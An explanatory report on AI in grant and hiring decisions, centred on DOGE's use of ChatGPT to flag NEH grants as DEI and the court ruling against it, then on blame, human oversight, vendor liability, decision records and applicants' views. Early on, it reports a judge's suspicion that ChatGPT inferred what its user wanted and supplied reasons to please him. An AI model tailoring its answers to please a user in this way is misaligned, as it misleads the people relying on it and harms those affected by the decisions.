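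Asking whether something relates "at all" to a broad idea encourages a yes. ChatGPT found DEI in a project to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the project would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period. It also found DEI in a museum of ornamental metalwork and in a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by asking the question more neutrally.

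Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not look at any applications. They relied on each grant's description, its size and whether any money remained to be paid. Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff ratings to produce the final lists. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation, and only about 40 awarded under President Biden survived. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had labelled as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone.

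#### The acting chairman

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, had legal authority over its grants. DOGE sent him the lists without telling him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for this work. When lawyers showed him examples, he disagreed with several. ChatGPT had linked a grant for digitising old books with movable flaps to DEI, saying it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said this mischaracterised the grant.

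He had raised a similar objection at the time. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that funding should continue where the stated rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component. But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The day before, Fox had told him that they were under "pressure from the top" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh admitted in testimony that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

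DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them with his permission, and sent them from email accounts outside NEH. The letters cited the agency's changed priorities and claimed that each grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had assessed whether individual recipients had complied. They did not mention ChatGPT or DEI. They gave McDonald's email address for urgent questions, although he had not chosen which grants to cancel and did not know how DOGE had chosen them.

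McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not accept this, because McDonald could not explain why DOGE had spared some grants and cancelled similar ones, and his own email described the decision as DOGE's. She called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". DOGE's role was advisory on paper, and government lawyers had told the Supreme Court that it was purely so. An AI score is likewise advisory only in name if the person with authority cannot reject it.

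#### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because the government had withdrawn money from private scholars over views it associated with DEI and over their perceived connection with the Biden administration. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants. DOGE also had no authority from Congress to cancel NEH grants.

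The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it". She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had read a ChatGPT rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

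The ruling does not prohibit government agencies from using AI to review grants. The cancellations would still have been unconstitutional if the classifier had been perfectly accurate, or if people had read the grants carefully and applied the same criteria, because the free-speech violation was targeting a viewpoint, whether or not a particular grant expressed it. If McDonald had really made the decisions himself, that would have removed the objection to DOGE's authority but not the two constitutional objections. McMahon did not decide the separate claim that cancelling the grants without considering them individually was arbitrary. A decision on that claim would have come closer to a ruling on the quality of the review.

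Other courts do not have to follow her decision, though they may find its reasoning persuasive. The constitutional rules she applied bind governments, not private foundations, so a foundation that blamed its software for a discriminatory rejection would face different laws. But the factual answer to that excuse would be much the same if the foundation's staff had chosen the tool, written the instructions and acted on the results.

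McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds. The order does not require immediate payment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Recipients may have to bring any claim for the money in a different court.

It was not immediately clear whether the government planned to appeal, according to the Associated Press report on the ruling carried by WTOP. The scholarly associations that sued have their own appeal over NEH's closure of offices and programmes, which McMahon had earlier excluded from the case. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, gave 29 May 2026 as the date for oral argument (ACLS, 2026).

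The scholars bore most of the consequences. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches English at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft. According to her complaint, NEH required her to take a year's leave to write it, then canceled the grant four weeks before it was due to start. Fox and Cavanaugh were defendants only in their official capacities, and the court awarded no damages. According to the same ACLS statement, McDonald had recently been nominated as NEH's permanent chair.

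### When the nearest person takes the blame

Fox and Cavanaugh had the power, and the government's lawyers tried to shift responsibility onto the machine. Often the blame instead falls on a person who had little power over the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator likewise absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

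One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. Early accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes, but the control room's designers had made the right action hard to see. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its crew, used to automated flight, mishandled the plane.

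The reviewer who confirms an AI rejection is the person most exposed to blame in a selection. Her name is in the log, and anyone who opens the application afterwards can find the strength she missed. They may not see that she had two minutes to read it, an AI summary that left the strength out, and a hundred more applications to finish that day. If the programme disciplines her but keeps the same software and timetable, the next reviewer will probably make the same mistake.

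McDonald only partly fits the idea. DOGE overruled him and put his name on its work, but he led the agency, disagreed with some of the choices, and let DOGE use his name anyway. A junior reviewer with no say over the process has a much better excuse. Lack of control reduces a person's responsibility for the outcome, but they can still be responsible for lending their authority to a process they know they don't control.

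#### Experiments on blame

The experimental evidence on blame comes mostly from driving, medicine and criminal justice. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car under shared human and machine control killed a pedestrian. People put more blame on whichever one had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the human more than the machine. A reviewer who confirms a mistaken AI rejection has also erred alongside a machine, so applicants and managers may blame her more than the system. This is an inference from fatal car crashes, and people may react differently to a rejected fellowship application.

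*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), by Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha, reports two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 participants each. Participants blamed AI systems and people to a similar degree for the same task. They expected both to justify their decisions, but assigned people more of the continuing duties, such as getting future decisions right. An AI system can produce a justification, but it cannot resign, pay compensation or change the programme's rules, so blaming it leaves the applicant with nobody to put things right.

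Expected blame can also affect whether people override a recommendation. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who had received advice from an AI system. When the system recommended standard treatment, doctors who accepted the advice were less exposed to blame for a bad result than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment offered doctors no comparable protection. A reviewer who expects to be judged this way has a reason to follow the AI system even when she doubts it. The bail judges were in a similar position, because a lenient recommendation partly shielded them from criticism.

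How responsible people feel can change independently of how much they are blamed, and the drone-crash experiment described earlier suggests that they feel less responsible when they have no meaningful choice. A programme can therefore end up with a reviewer who feels that the system made the decision and a director who believes the reviewer did. Because telling reviewers that they are accountable will not fix this, the programme has to either give them the conditions for effective oversight or tell them that they are only advising and have the director answer for the decisions.

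### Whether oversight rules excuse bad tools

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, takes the criticism further, arguing that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made entirely by machines, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required human input to be meaningful. All relied on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

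Green's argument rests on evidence that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. If so, a rule requiring oversight does not provide the intended protection, but it does make a controversial tool easier to adopt, because an agency can answer each objection by pointing to the human who has the last word. Green argues that the rule also creates "moral crumple zones" by shifting responsibility from the officials who bought the tool and the company that sold it to the front-line worker who uses it.

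He proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public, or a body that represents it, must then review and approve the justification before the agency goes ahead. Under this scheme, a research council that wanted to adopt AI screening would have to do more than promise that staff would confirm each rejection. It would have to run something like the joint tests of reviewers and AI described earlier, publish the results, and drop the plan if reviewers missed too many errors.

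The evidence on human oversight is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. Reviewers at the "la Caixa" Foundation rescued more than a third of the flagged proposals in 2023, and hotline screeners did not follow some of the risk scores that a software fault had corrupted. These results are evidence against the claim that people always defer to the machine, though they don't prove that oversight improved the final decisions. They do little to weaken his proposal, because if oversight works in some settings and fails in others, an agency has more reason to test its own arrangement before relying on it.

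Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that an organisation may involve a person for reasons other than accuracy, such as giving reasons, treating the applicant with dignity, slowing the process down or being answerable for it. A reviewer who fails Green's test for catching errors could still be worth having because she can talk to a rejected applicant. The danger is that an organisation will switch between these purposes when challenged. It should have evidence that its reviewers prevent mistakes if it says that they do, and it should not give the job to a temporary reader with no authority if it says that reviewers are there to be accountable.

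#### Designing for unreliable overseers

Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable but draws a less drastic conclusion. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he borrows an idea from democratic theory and proposes treating the people who oversee AI the way democracies treat officials. Democracies do not assume that officials are wise and honest, so they hold elections at fixed intervals, divide powers, require officials to give reasons and let courts review decisions. People can trust the government more because the system plans for its failures.

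Laux sets out six principles covering justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability before courts, and transparency. A fellowship programme could apply them by appointing overseers for one funding call at a time, having more than one person confirm a rejection, and giving the audit to someone who did not choose the software. These measures don't require overseers to be exceptionally vigilant. Laux also distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects it afterwards. This affects who is responsible for what, because a reviewer whose approval is needed for a rejection has a direct part in it, while an auditor who samples rejections a month later answers for the quality of the audit.

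Green would restrict the tool until the institution had justified using it, and Laux would add checks because human overseers are likely to fail. A funder can do both. Green's requirement of public approval fits a government agency better than a private foundation, which has no electorate. A foundation's trustees could still demand the same evidence before buying the tool. Laux's principles fit either kind of funder, but they are suggestions for institutional design, and he did not test whether they reduce errors.

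Formal checks can also fail all at once. NEH had peer reviewers, a council with statutory duties, and a chairman who normally had to receive the council's recommendation before deciding on an application. An advocate of institutional oversight would want roughly these checks, but DOGE bypassed all of them. The courts eventually stopped it, which supports Laux's emphasis on outside review, though the ruling came 13 months after the letters, when several of the grant periods had ended or were nearly over.

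### The vendor's share

OpenAI was not a defendant in the humanities grants case. It supplied a general-purpose tool, and DOGE decided what to ask it. A company that sells applicant-screening software is more involved, since it may design the score, choose the training data and build the step that screens people out. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, concerns whether such a company can be directly liable for discrimination in hiring.

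Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. American employment law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. Workday argued that it was none of these and that its customers controlled their own hiring.

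In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the case to continue because it could be an agent of the employers. According to the complaint, employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday's software, which rejected some candidates and recommended others. Lin distinguished this from supplying a simple tool, such as a spreadsheet, that carries out the employer's instructions. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but kept the claim that the software had a discriminatory effect.

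In May 2025, the judge let the age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. Workday said that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period, so the group could be enormous. At that stage, the court considered only whether the applicants' situations were similar enough for them to proceed together. Neither order found that the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

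The reasoning resembles the EU court's SCHUFA ruling, in which a credit agency's score counted as a decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. Both courts focused on what the software does in practice rather than on the contract. If other courts agree, a vendor will not be able to avoid liability just by describing its product as decision support. Holding the vendor liable does not absolve the customer. An employer can share liability with its agent, and it chose the product, decided how much to rely on the scores and could have checked who was being rejected.

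A fair division would make each party answer for what it controls. The vendor should answer for defects that only it can find, such as a model that penalises gaps in employment because of its training data. The funder or employer should answer for the cut-off, the time it gives reviewers, and continuing to use a tool after an audit has found a problem. The funder or employer often can't tell which kind of error occurred, because the vendor treats the model as a trade secret. A funder can deal with this by writing a contract that requires notice of every model update, access to logs, and cooperation with audits and legal claims. A vendor's promise to cover the funder's legal costs would help the funder's budget, but it wouldn't help a rejected applicant find out what happened.

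### A record of who decided

When the humanities groups sued, the government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. They did not show who had selected the grants, what criteria they had applied or what they had read, and did not mention ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a proper search, the government handed over about 3,700 more. The account of McDonald, Fox and the prompt exists only because a court could compel people to produce emails and testify under oath. Most rejected applicants will never have that power, so a funder that wants to be accountable to them has to create the evidence as it makes each decision.

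A decision record should let an outsider work out who decided, on what basis, and whether they could have decided otherwise. It should include the items Technopolis Group recommends, such as the tool's version and the reviewer's response to its output, along with a few others. The table compares a minimum record with what happened at NEH.

| What to record | The humanities grants |
|---|---|
| Tool, version and date, with the full prompt and any cut-off score | Fox's prompt came out only through the lawsuits |
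| Material the AI system processed, and material the reviewer opened | Both used short descriptions, and no one at DOGE opened an application |
| The AI output exactly as the reviewer saw it, and when she saw it | DOGE put ChatGPT's reasons in its lists without telling McDonald their source |
| The reviewer's verdict and reasons, before and after seeing the output | There was no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh checked ChatGPT's reasons |
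| The named decision-maker, and anyone who disagreed or was overruled | The letters carried McDonald's name, and his objection was in a private email |

The review software can capture most of this automatically, which saves time and is more reliable than asking staff to fill in a form afterwards, but only the reviewer can supply her reasons. The software should save the AI output itself, because running the same prompt again may give a different answer, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time somebody complains.

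The record should identify the person who actually gave the approval, what authority they had, and whether they could have refused. A printed signature would have pointed an outsider to McDonald, whereas a log of which account approved each cancellation and which account sent the letter would have pointed to DOGE. If a director approves 600 rejections with one click, the log should show one click, so that nobody can later present it as 600 separate decisions.

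Such a log can show that a reviewer had a proposal open for six minutes, but not that she read it. Detailed monitoring may also lead reviewers to scroll through pages they aren't reading to appear attentive. Seeded cases are a better test of attention. The log is most useful for identifying reviewers who never opened a proposal and so cannot have considered it.

Reviewers may object to having their names on rejections, and many funders keep them anonymous so that they can be frank. The record can identify each reviewer by a code, with the key available to an auditor, an appeal body or a court. The decision-maker's name should be public, because that person accepts the authority to refuse people and should answer for using it.

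Funders also have to keep the records long enough. Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which is shorter than many annual funding cycles. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The longer period makes more sense for a grant programme, because an applicant may not suspect a problem until her second or third rejection. The documents describing DOGE's use of ChatGPT became public only in March 2026, 11 months after the letters went out.

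A funder can test its records before anyone complains. It could draw 20 decisions at random, most of them rejections, and give the records to someone from another department. For each decision, this tester would try to work out from the records who made it, what the decision-maker had read, and whether they had followed the AI recommendation and why. If the tester has to phone the programme office to find out, an applicant's lawyer would have to as well, and by then the reviewer may have left.

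## How applicants experience automated and impersonal decisions

An investigator with a good decision record can work out who rejected an application and why, but the applicant usually sees only an email. She doesn't know whether a panel discussed her proposal at length or a program rejected it immediately, so she has to judge the process by the email's wording and how quickly it came. Ji points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) that researchers who study human oversight usually focus on the person operating the AI system rather than the person subject to the decision.

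### The parts of procedural justice

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of the process behind a decision, as distinct from its outcome. People can think a process was fair or unfair whether they win or lose. Psychologists divide procedural justice in different ways, but five parts matter most in a selection.

Voice is the chance to make your case and have it affect the result. A fellowship form that allows 100 words for a whole career gives applicants little voice, whoever reads it. Consistency means applying the same standards to everyone, and neutrality means having no prejudice or personal stake. A tool that marks down every applicant with a gap in employment is consistent, but it isn't neutral towards people who took time off to raise children. Respect includes courtesy, honesty and not wasting people's time. Correctability means somebody can fix a mistake.

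Research on hiring uses a similar list. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites Gilliland's 1993 account, which includes the opportunity to perform, consistency, explanation, respectful treatment and the test's relevance to the job.

According to *The Impact of Algorithmic Resume Screening on Applicants' Perceptions*, Noble and colleagues found in 2021 that people rated algorithmic CV screening as less fair than human screening on every part of Gilliland's account except consistency.

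These are all measures of how fair a process seems. A biased panel that writes kind letters may score higher than a careful one that sends form emails. An organisation therefore can't use applicants' satisfaction to show that its decisions are accurate or unbiased. It still has reason to care about satisfaction, since people who feel badly treated may not apply again.

### Three complaints with different remedies

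Rejected applicants often say that a machine turned them down. They may mean that no person read their application, that the process treated them as a statistic, or that nobody told them why they failed. Each complaint can be true without the others, and all three can be true of a process that doesn't use AI.

| What happened to the application | No person read it | Treated as a statistic | No reason given |
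|---|---|---|---|
| A panel discussed it at length, then sent a form email | No | No | Yes |
| An officer looked only at the applicant's university, then sent a form email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system assessed its arguments and sent specific comments | Yes | Arguably not | No |
| An AI system scored it by its resemblance to past failures, and a form email followed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three complaints apply to the hurried officer, who uses no software. Adding a human reader would answer the first complaint, but a reader who rejects everyone from universities whose graduates have done badly before still treats applicants as statistics. Giving reasons would answer only the third complaint.

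A fair comparison is therefore between AI and the process it would replace. In most large selections, applications are read briefly, and rejected applicants get a form rejection with no feedback. Many studies instead compare AI with an attentive human reader, which few applicants get.

### Early research on fairness and dignity

The best-known early studies asked people to judge imaginary decisions. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, gave 228 Americans descriptions of management decisions attributed to either a person or an algorithm. Some decisions called for "mechanical" skills, such as processing numbers, and others for "human" skills, such as subjective judgement.

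Participants thought the algorithm and the manager equally fair and trustworthy for mechanical tasks, but for human tasks they thought the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy, and felt worse about its decisions. Lee had predicted that people would think algorithms fairer for human tasks because they would seem less biased where a manager had room for favouritism. Participants doubted that an algorithm had the intuition for these tasks, and some found it dehumanising for a machine to evaluate a person. Participants also liked that a human manager could give them recognition, which an algorithm did not offer.

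For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a small British city about invented cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan or a promotion. One participant objected that the system was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignoring the ability of the man being judged. Others disliked having nobody to negotiate with. They accepted a refusal more readily if the person could have done something about it, such as asking for a smaller loan, and less readily if it depended on gender or place of birth.

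The team then tested four styles of explanation online, with 325 people in one experiment and 65 in another. The style made a clear difference only when the same participant saw several styles. Applicants normally get one explanation at most, so a programme may gain little from refining the style. The researchers had also dropped a question about whether people could express their views, partly because it sounded odd when applied to a computer. The online results therefore don't cover this ability, known as voice, which may be the part of procedural justice that automation affects most.

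Lee ran her experiment in 2016, and neither study involved a language model like today's, which can discuss an applicant's arguments in ordinary prose. People may no longer assume that a computer can only work with numbers. The participants in both studies also had nothing at stake.

### What British jobseekers expect

*Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), which Revealing Reality produced for the ICO, reports on four online focus groups with 33 people who had recently applied for jobs. The agency deliberately recruited many people from groups that biased tools might harm, and it filled one focus group with people who had negative views of automation. The results show the range of people's reasons, but they can't be used to estimate how common each view is in Britain.

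Every participant reacted badly to the idea of a fully automated decision. Most were comfortable with software that checked whether an application had arrived on time with the right documents. They were more worried about keyword searches, because a good candidate might describe her experience in different words. When software scored tests and recommended candidates, most disliked it even with a person overseeing it. Some thought human checks at that stage would waste time, since the employer could have just read the applications instead.

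Participants generally assumed that people made better decisions, but they struggled to explain why, beyond mentioning common sense and an ability to read between the lines. A few who had experienced prejudice were more hopeful about machines. One described an interviewer whose face drops at a candidate's age or sex, and thought software would at least be consistent.

None of the participants could remember an employer telling them that it used automated decisions. They guessed from how fast a rejection came or from getting identical emails from different companies. These are weak clues, because a recruiter can read an application carefully and still send a standard email. Applicants may often start out unhappy about not getting a reason and come to believe that no person read their application. Conversely, an AI system can now write a specific, friendly rejection for an application that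 no person opened. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that UK jobseekers have a right to know about solely automated decisions and to ask for human review. They are unlikely to use these rights if they can't tell what happened.

Applicants also treated the process impersonally. One estimated that about 1% of their applications got a response, and some had started pressing "Quick Apply" for as many jobs as possible. An employer who receives hundreds of such applications has less time for each, which gives applicants another reason to apply in bulk.

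People's views also depended on whose place they imagined themselves in. One participant was applying for more senior jobs, and so was unlikely to be rejected for a junior post. This participant did not mind if software discarded a few of the better candidates for a junior post, because ten people who could do the job would remain. That reasoning makes sense for the employer but doesn't help the discarded candidates.

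### Experiments with acceptance and rejection

*The Impact of Algorithmic Resume Screening on Applicants' Perceptions* offers some evidence that people complain about AI for reasons beyond resentment at being rejected. In the first of its three experiments, 249 people imagined applying to a fictional company that screened CVs with either AI or a human resources team. In the other two, with 210 people and 392 American jobseekers respectively, participants also got an email telling them whether they had passed.

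In all three experiments, people who read about AI screening expected more strongly that the company would treat them as objects or numbers, by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. They also found the company less attractive and were more inclined to speak badly of it. Where an experiment included an acceptance or rejection email, the effect of AI was about the same for accepted and rejected applicants. The effect also remained after the researchers accounted for how fair people thought the process was, which suggests that feeling like a number is partly a separate complaint from unfairness.

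However, the human alternative in these experiments was idealized. The human version of the advert promised "an in-depth screening of your application" by the team, while the AI version promised only that software would evaluate the CV and select candidates automatically. Participants may have been reacting to the thoroughness as much as to the human involvement. A third group told that a busy recruiter would spend 30 seconds on each CV would have been a more useful comparison.

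Other experiments also found suspicion of AI. Researchers at CUHK Business School in Hong Kong asked nearly 700 people to imagine decisions about their own promotion or performance review. Participants reacted more negatively when an AI system made the decision. *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, from the University of Kansas, describes a study in which nearly 250 people applied for a role in an online exercise and then learned whether they had succeeded. The researchers advise employers not to tell applicants that their AI is unbiased, because applicants won't believe it and may resent the claim. An employer could publish its test results instead, which would at least give applicants something to check.

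Results for rejected applicants are mixed. In some other experiments, people who received bad news thought it fairer when it came from AI than from a person. A rejection from a machine may feel less like a personal slight or be easier to dismiss, either of which would make it less painful without improving the decision.

Human review after a rejection also seems to help. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two 2026 studies by Zhou and colleagues in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the employer. But applicants can't normally see how carefully the manager looked, so a promise of review could reassure them just as much when the review is cursory.

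### AI interviews with real applicants

The largest study of applicants who had something at stake gave much more favourable results for AI. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial check to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and made the hiring decision, and applicants knew this.

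Of the 13,079 applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI over a human recruiter. This was probably partly for convenience, because the AI could interview them at any time, including straight after the invitation, while the wait for a human recruiter was much longer. Among applicants who came in person, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who took part remotely.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
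|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received a job offer | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Offers that applicants accepted | 93.6% | 92.1% |
| Willingness to recommend the company (out of 10) | 8.84 | 8.97 |
| Survey respondents who reported gender discrimination | 6.0% | 3.3% |

Applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally fair. They found the AI less natural to talk to, but no more stressful. The small differences in accepted offers and in willingness to recommend the company could be due to chance. The difference in reported discrimination is less likely to be due to chance, but it is based on only 62 reports about AI interviews and 22 about human ones.

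Applicants ended 5% of the AI interviews because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems. People who dislike AI enough to end the interview may also be less likely to fill in a survey, so the ratings could be somewhat too high. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the recruitment company, which the paper discloses.

#### Whether applicants were heard

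The AI gave applicants more opportunity to put their case than human recruiters did, judging by the number of topics covered. Half of the AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Human recruiters more often cut the conversation short once they had decided that the applicant was unsuitable. However, applicants asked the AI fewer questions, so they may have learned less about the job.

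In the September 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute much of the AI's advantage to consistency. The AI asked applicants about the same things in much the same way while still responding to what each one said, whereas human recruiters varied. Jabarian and Henkel also report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person. Some may have expected a person to judge them more harshly, though the study did not establish this.

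#### Attitudes, choices and outcomes

Applicants' general attitudes toward AI were a poor guide to which interviewer they chose. Of the survey respondents who expected AI to affect them negatively at work, 65% had still picked the AI interviewer. An employer who had asked only about attitudes might have concluded that these applicants would refuse one.

The company also randomly assigned applicants to receive its survey either straight after the interview or after the final decision. Average answers did not differ detectably between the two groups. Fewer than one in ten applicants received an offer, so most who answered after the decision had probably been rejected. Rejection therefore does not seem to have changed their opinion of the interview much. The test does not compare people rejected after an AI interview with people rejected after a human one, and human recruiters made all the rejections.

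That last point explains much of the apparent conflict with the British focus groups. The Filipino applicants chose who would interview them, while the British jobseekers objected to a machine deciding the outcome. A person could sensibly prefer to talk to an AI at midnight and still want a human to decide whether to hire her. The jobs, countries and samples also differed.

People may not complete an AI interview even when it is convenient and a human makes the decision. In a hiring experiment reported in *Better Together* (2025), recruiters made the decisions, but only about a quarter of the applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, which may explain the low completion rate. The experiment had no human interview of the same length for comparison.

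None of these studies asked grant applicants about AI. A research proposal can take months to write, and its author often expects other scientists in her field to judge it and send comments. She might therefore mind her proposal going unread much more than a jobseeker would mind the same happening to a CV he sent to 50 employers. But she may also have received three contradictory reviews of her last proposal and be ready to try something else.

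### The argument for a right to a human decision

Evidence that people dislike automated rejections does not establish that they have a right to avoid them. It isn't irrelevant, however. Shany (2023), who studied how lawmakers have justified new human rights, lists broad political support as one of the grounds, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem. The moral argument for a right to a human decision goes roughly like this:

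1. Anyone whose application fails deserves a hearing, a judgement of her as an individual, and an answer from someone responsible.
2. Only a human decision-maker can provide these.
3. Therefore, every applicant has a right to a human decision.

The best-known critic of a right to a human decision is the American legal scholar Aziz Huq. His paper *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) covers decisions by the state, such as those on welfare, employment and bail. According to Cary Coglianese's essay *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, Huq examines the possible justifications for the right and finds none of them adequate. He suggests that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

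Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, are wary of this kind of reasoning. They criticise the assumption that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement, and argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. In selections, the disagreement is mostly about whether a human decision is necessary, or sufficient, for the three things in the first premise.

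#### A hearing

A human decision does not guarantee that an applicant is heard, since the person responsible may barely look at the application, as some hiring managers in the ICO's study did. A language model can process every page of every application. If being heard means only that what an applicant wrote can affect the result, a well-designed AI system may give applicants a better chance of being heard than a tired reviewer does.

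Many people also want another person to know what they have done and take it seriously, which is probably part of what participants in Lee's experiment meant by recognition. Neither an AI score nor a reviewer who never opens the file can give them this. This wish therefore supports a right to have a person read the application, which is more demanding than a right to have a person decide.

#### Judgement as an individual

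Applicants' complaint that they are treated as statistics is harder to assess, because almost any selection involves generalising from other people. A reviewer who expects a chemist with ten good papers to write an eleventh is relying on what usually happens with such chemists. Her reasoning has the same form as a statistical prediction, even if she doesn't calculate a percentage. She may also use cruder generalisations about age, accent or university without noticing.

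An applicant can reasonably ask that the decision take account of facts that make her case different. Suppose she published nothing for two years because she was caring for her father. A scoring tool that counts papers will miss this. A human reviewer might allow for it, and so might a language model that reads her covering letter, if its instructions permit. Human reviewers are most needed for the unusual applications that models tend to misjudge. A model may not flag these as difficult, so people would also have to read applications it did not flag.

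#### An answer from someone

The strongest part of the argument is that someone should be able to answer for a rejection, which an AI system can't do. But that person need not have made each decision. A programme director could answer for an AI system's rejections if she chose the criteria, knew how often the system erred, and could look into an applicant's case and reverse the result.

Some people would find this inadequate because the director is defending a judgement that no person made. She can explain why the system gave the proposal a low score, but not why she or any colleague thought it weak. That hardly matters for an eligibility rule, but an applicant rejected on merit may feel that a person should have reached that opinion of the proposal.

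#### Whether a simple rule is still useful

Each reason therefore supports something slightly different from a right to a human decision. That right might still be worth having because it is simple. An applicant can ask whether a person decided, but she has no way of knowing whether a tool makes fewer errors than a panel, so a right to a better decision would be very difficult for her to enforce.

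A simple rule is weak because an organisation can satisfy it on paper. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the purposes of the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to protect people's agency by other means, alongside or instead of a human in the loop. Like Green's criticism of oversight rules, this conclusion is harsher than the mixed evidence on human reviewers requires. But if the person who decides gives the application no real attention, the applicant gets none of the three things the right was supposed to protect.

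### The funding lottery

A lottery is a useful test of the argument because it is even less personal than an AI score. Some research funders run partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove the proposals that are not good enough and the funder then draws the winners at random from the rest. During the draw, nobody hears the applicants or considers them as individuals, and the only reason the funder can truthfully give applicants who lose is bad luck.

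Some applicants accept being selected by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand, which awards its Explorer Grants this way, published a survey of its applicants in 2020. Of the 126 who replied, 63% thought a lottery was an acceptable way to award those grants and 25% did not. For other types of grant, 40% favoured lotteries and 37% were against. Past winners were more supportive than losers. Fewer than four in ten of those invited responded, and all the respondents had chosen to apply to a programme with a lottery, so researchers in general may be less willing to accept one.

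Random selection also appeals to some people outside research. One participant whom Binns and colleagues interviewed quoted a Batman villain to make the point that choosing completely at random might be fair.

These results suggest that people don't object to decisions just because they are impersonal. One likely explanation is that losing a draw doesn't imply that an applicant's work is worse than the winners'. A researcher who loses has passed the quality check and had the same chance as everyone else in the draw. If an AI system instead ranks her proposal 81st when there is money for 80, her work has been judged worse than someone else's, and she may reasonably want to know who made that judgment. A draw is also easy to understand and hard to bias, whereas she would have to trust that the AI ranking is fair.

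A partial lottery still involves human judgement, because people normally decide which proposals are good enough to enter the draw. The New Zealand survey is therefore no evidence that applicants would accept an AI system that decided who could enter. It fits better with using chance near the funding line, or among all the proposals that pass screening, as some of the "la Caixa" reviewers wanted.

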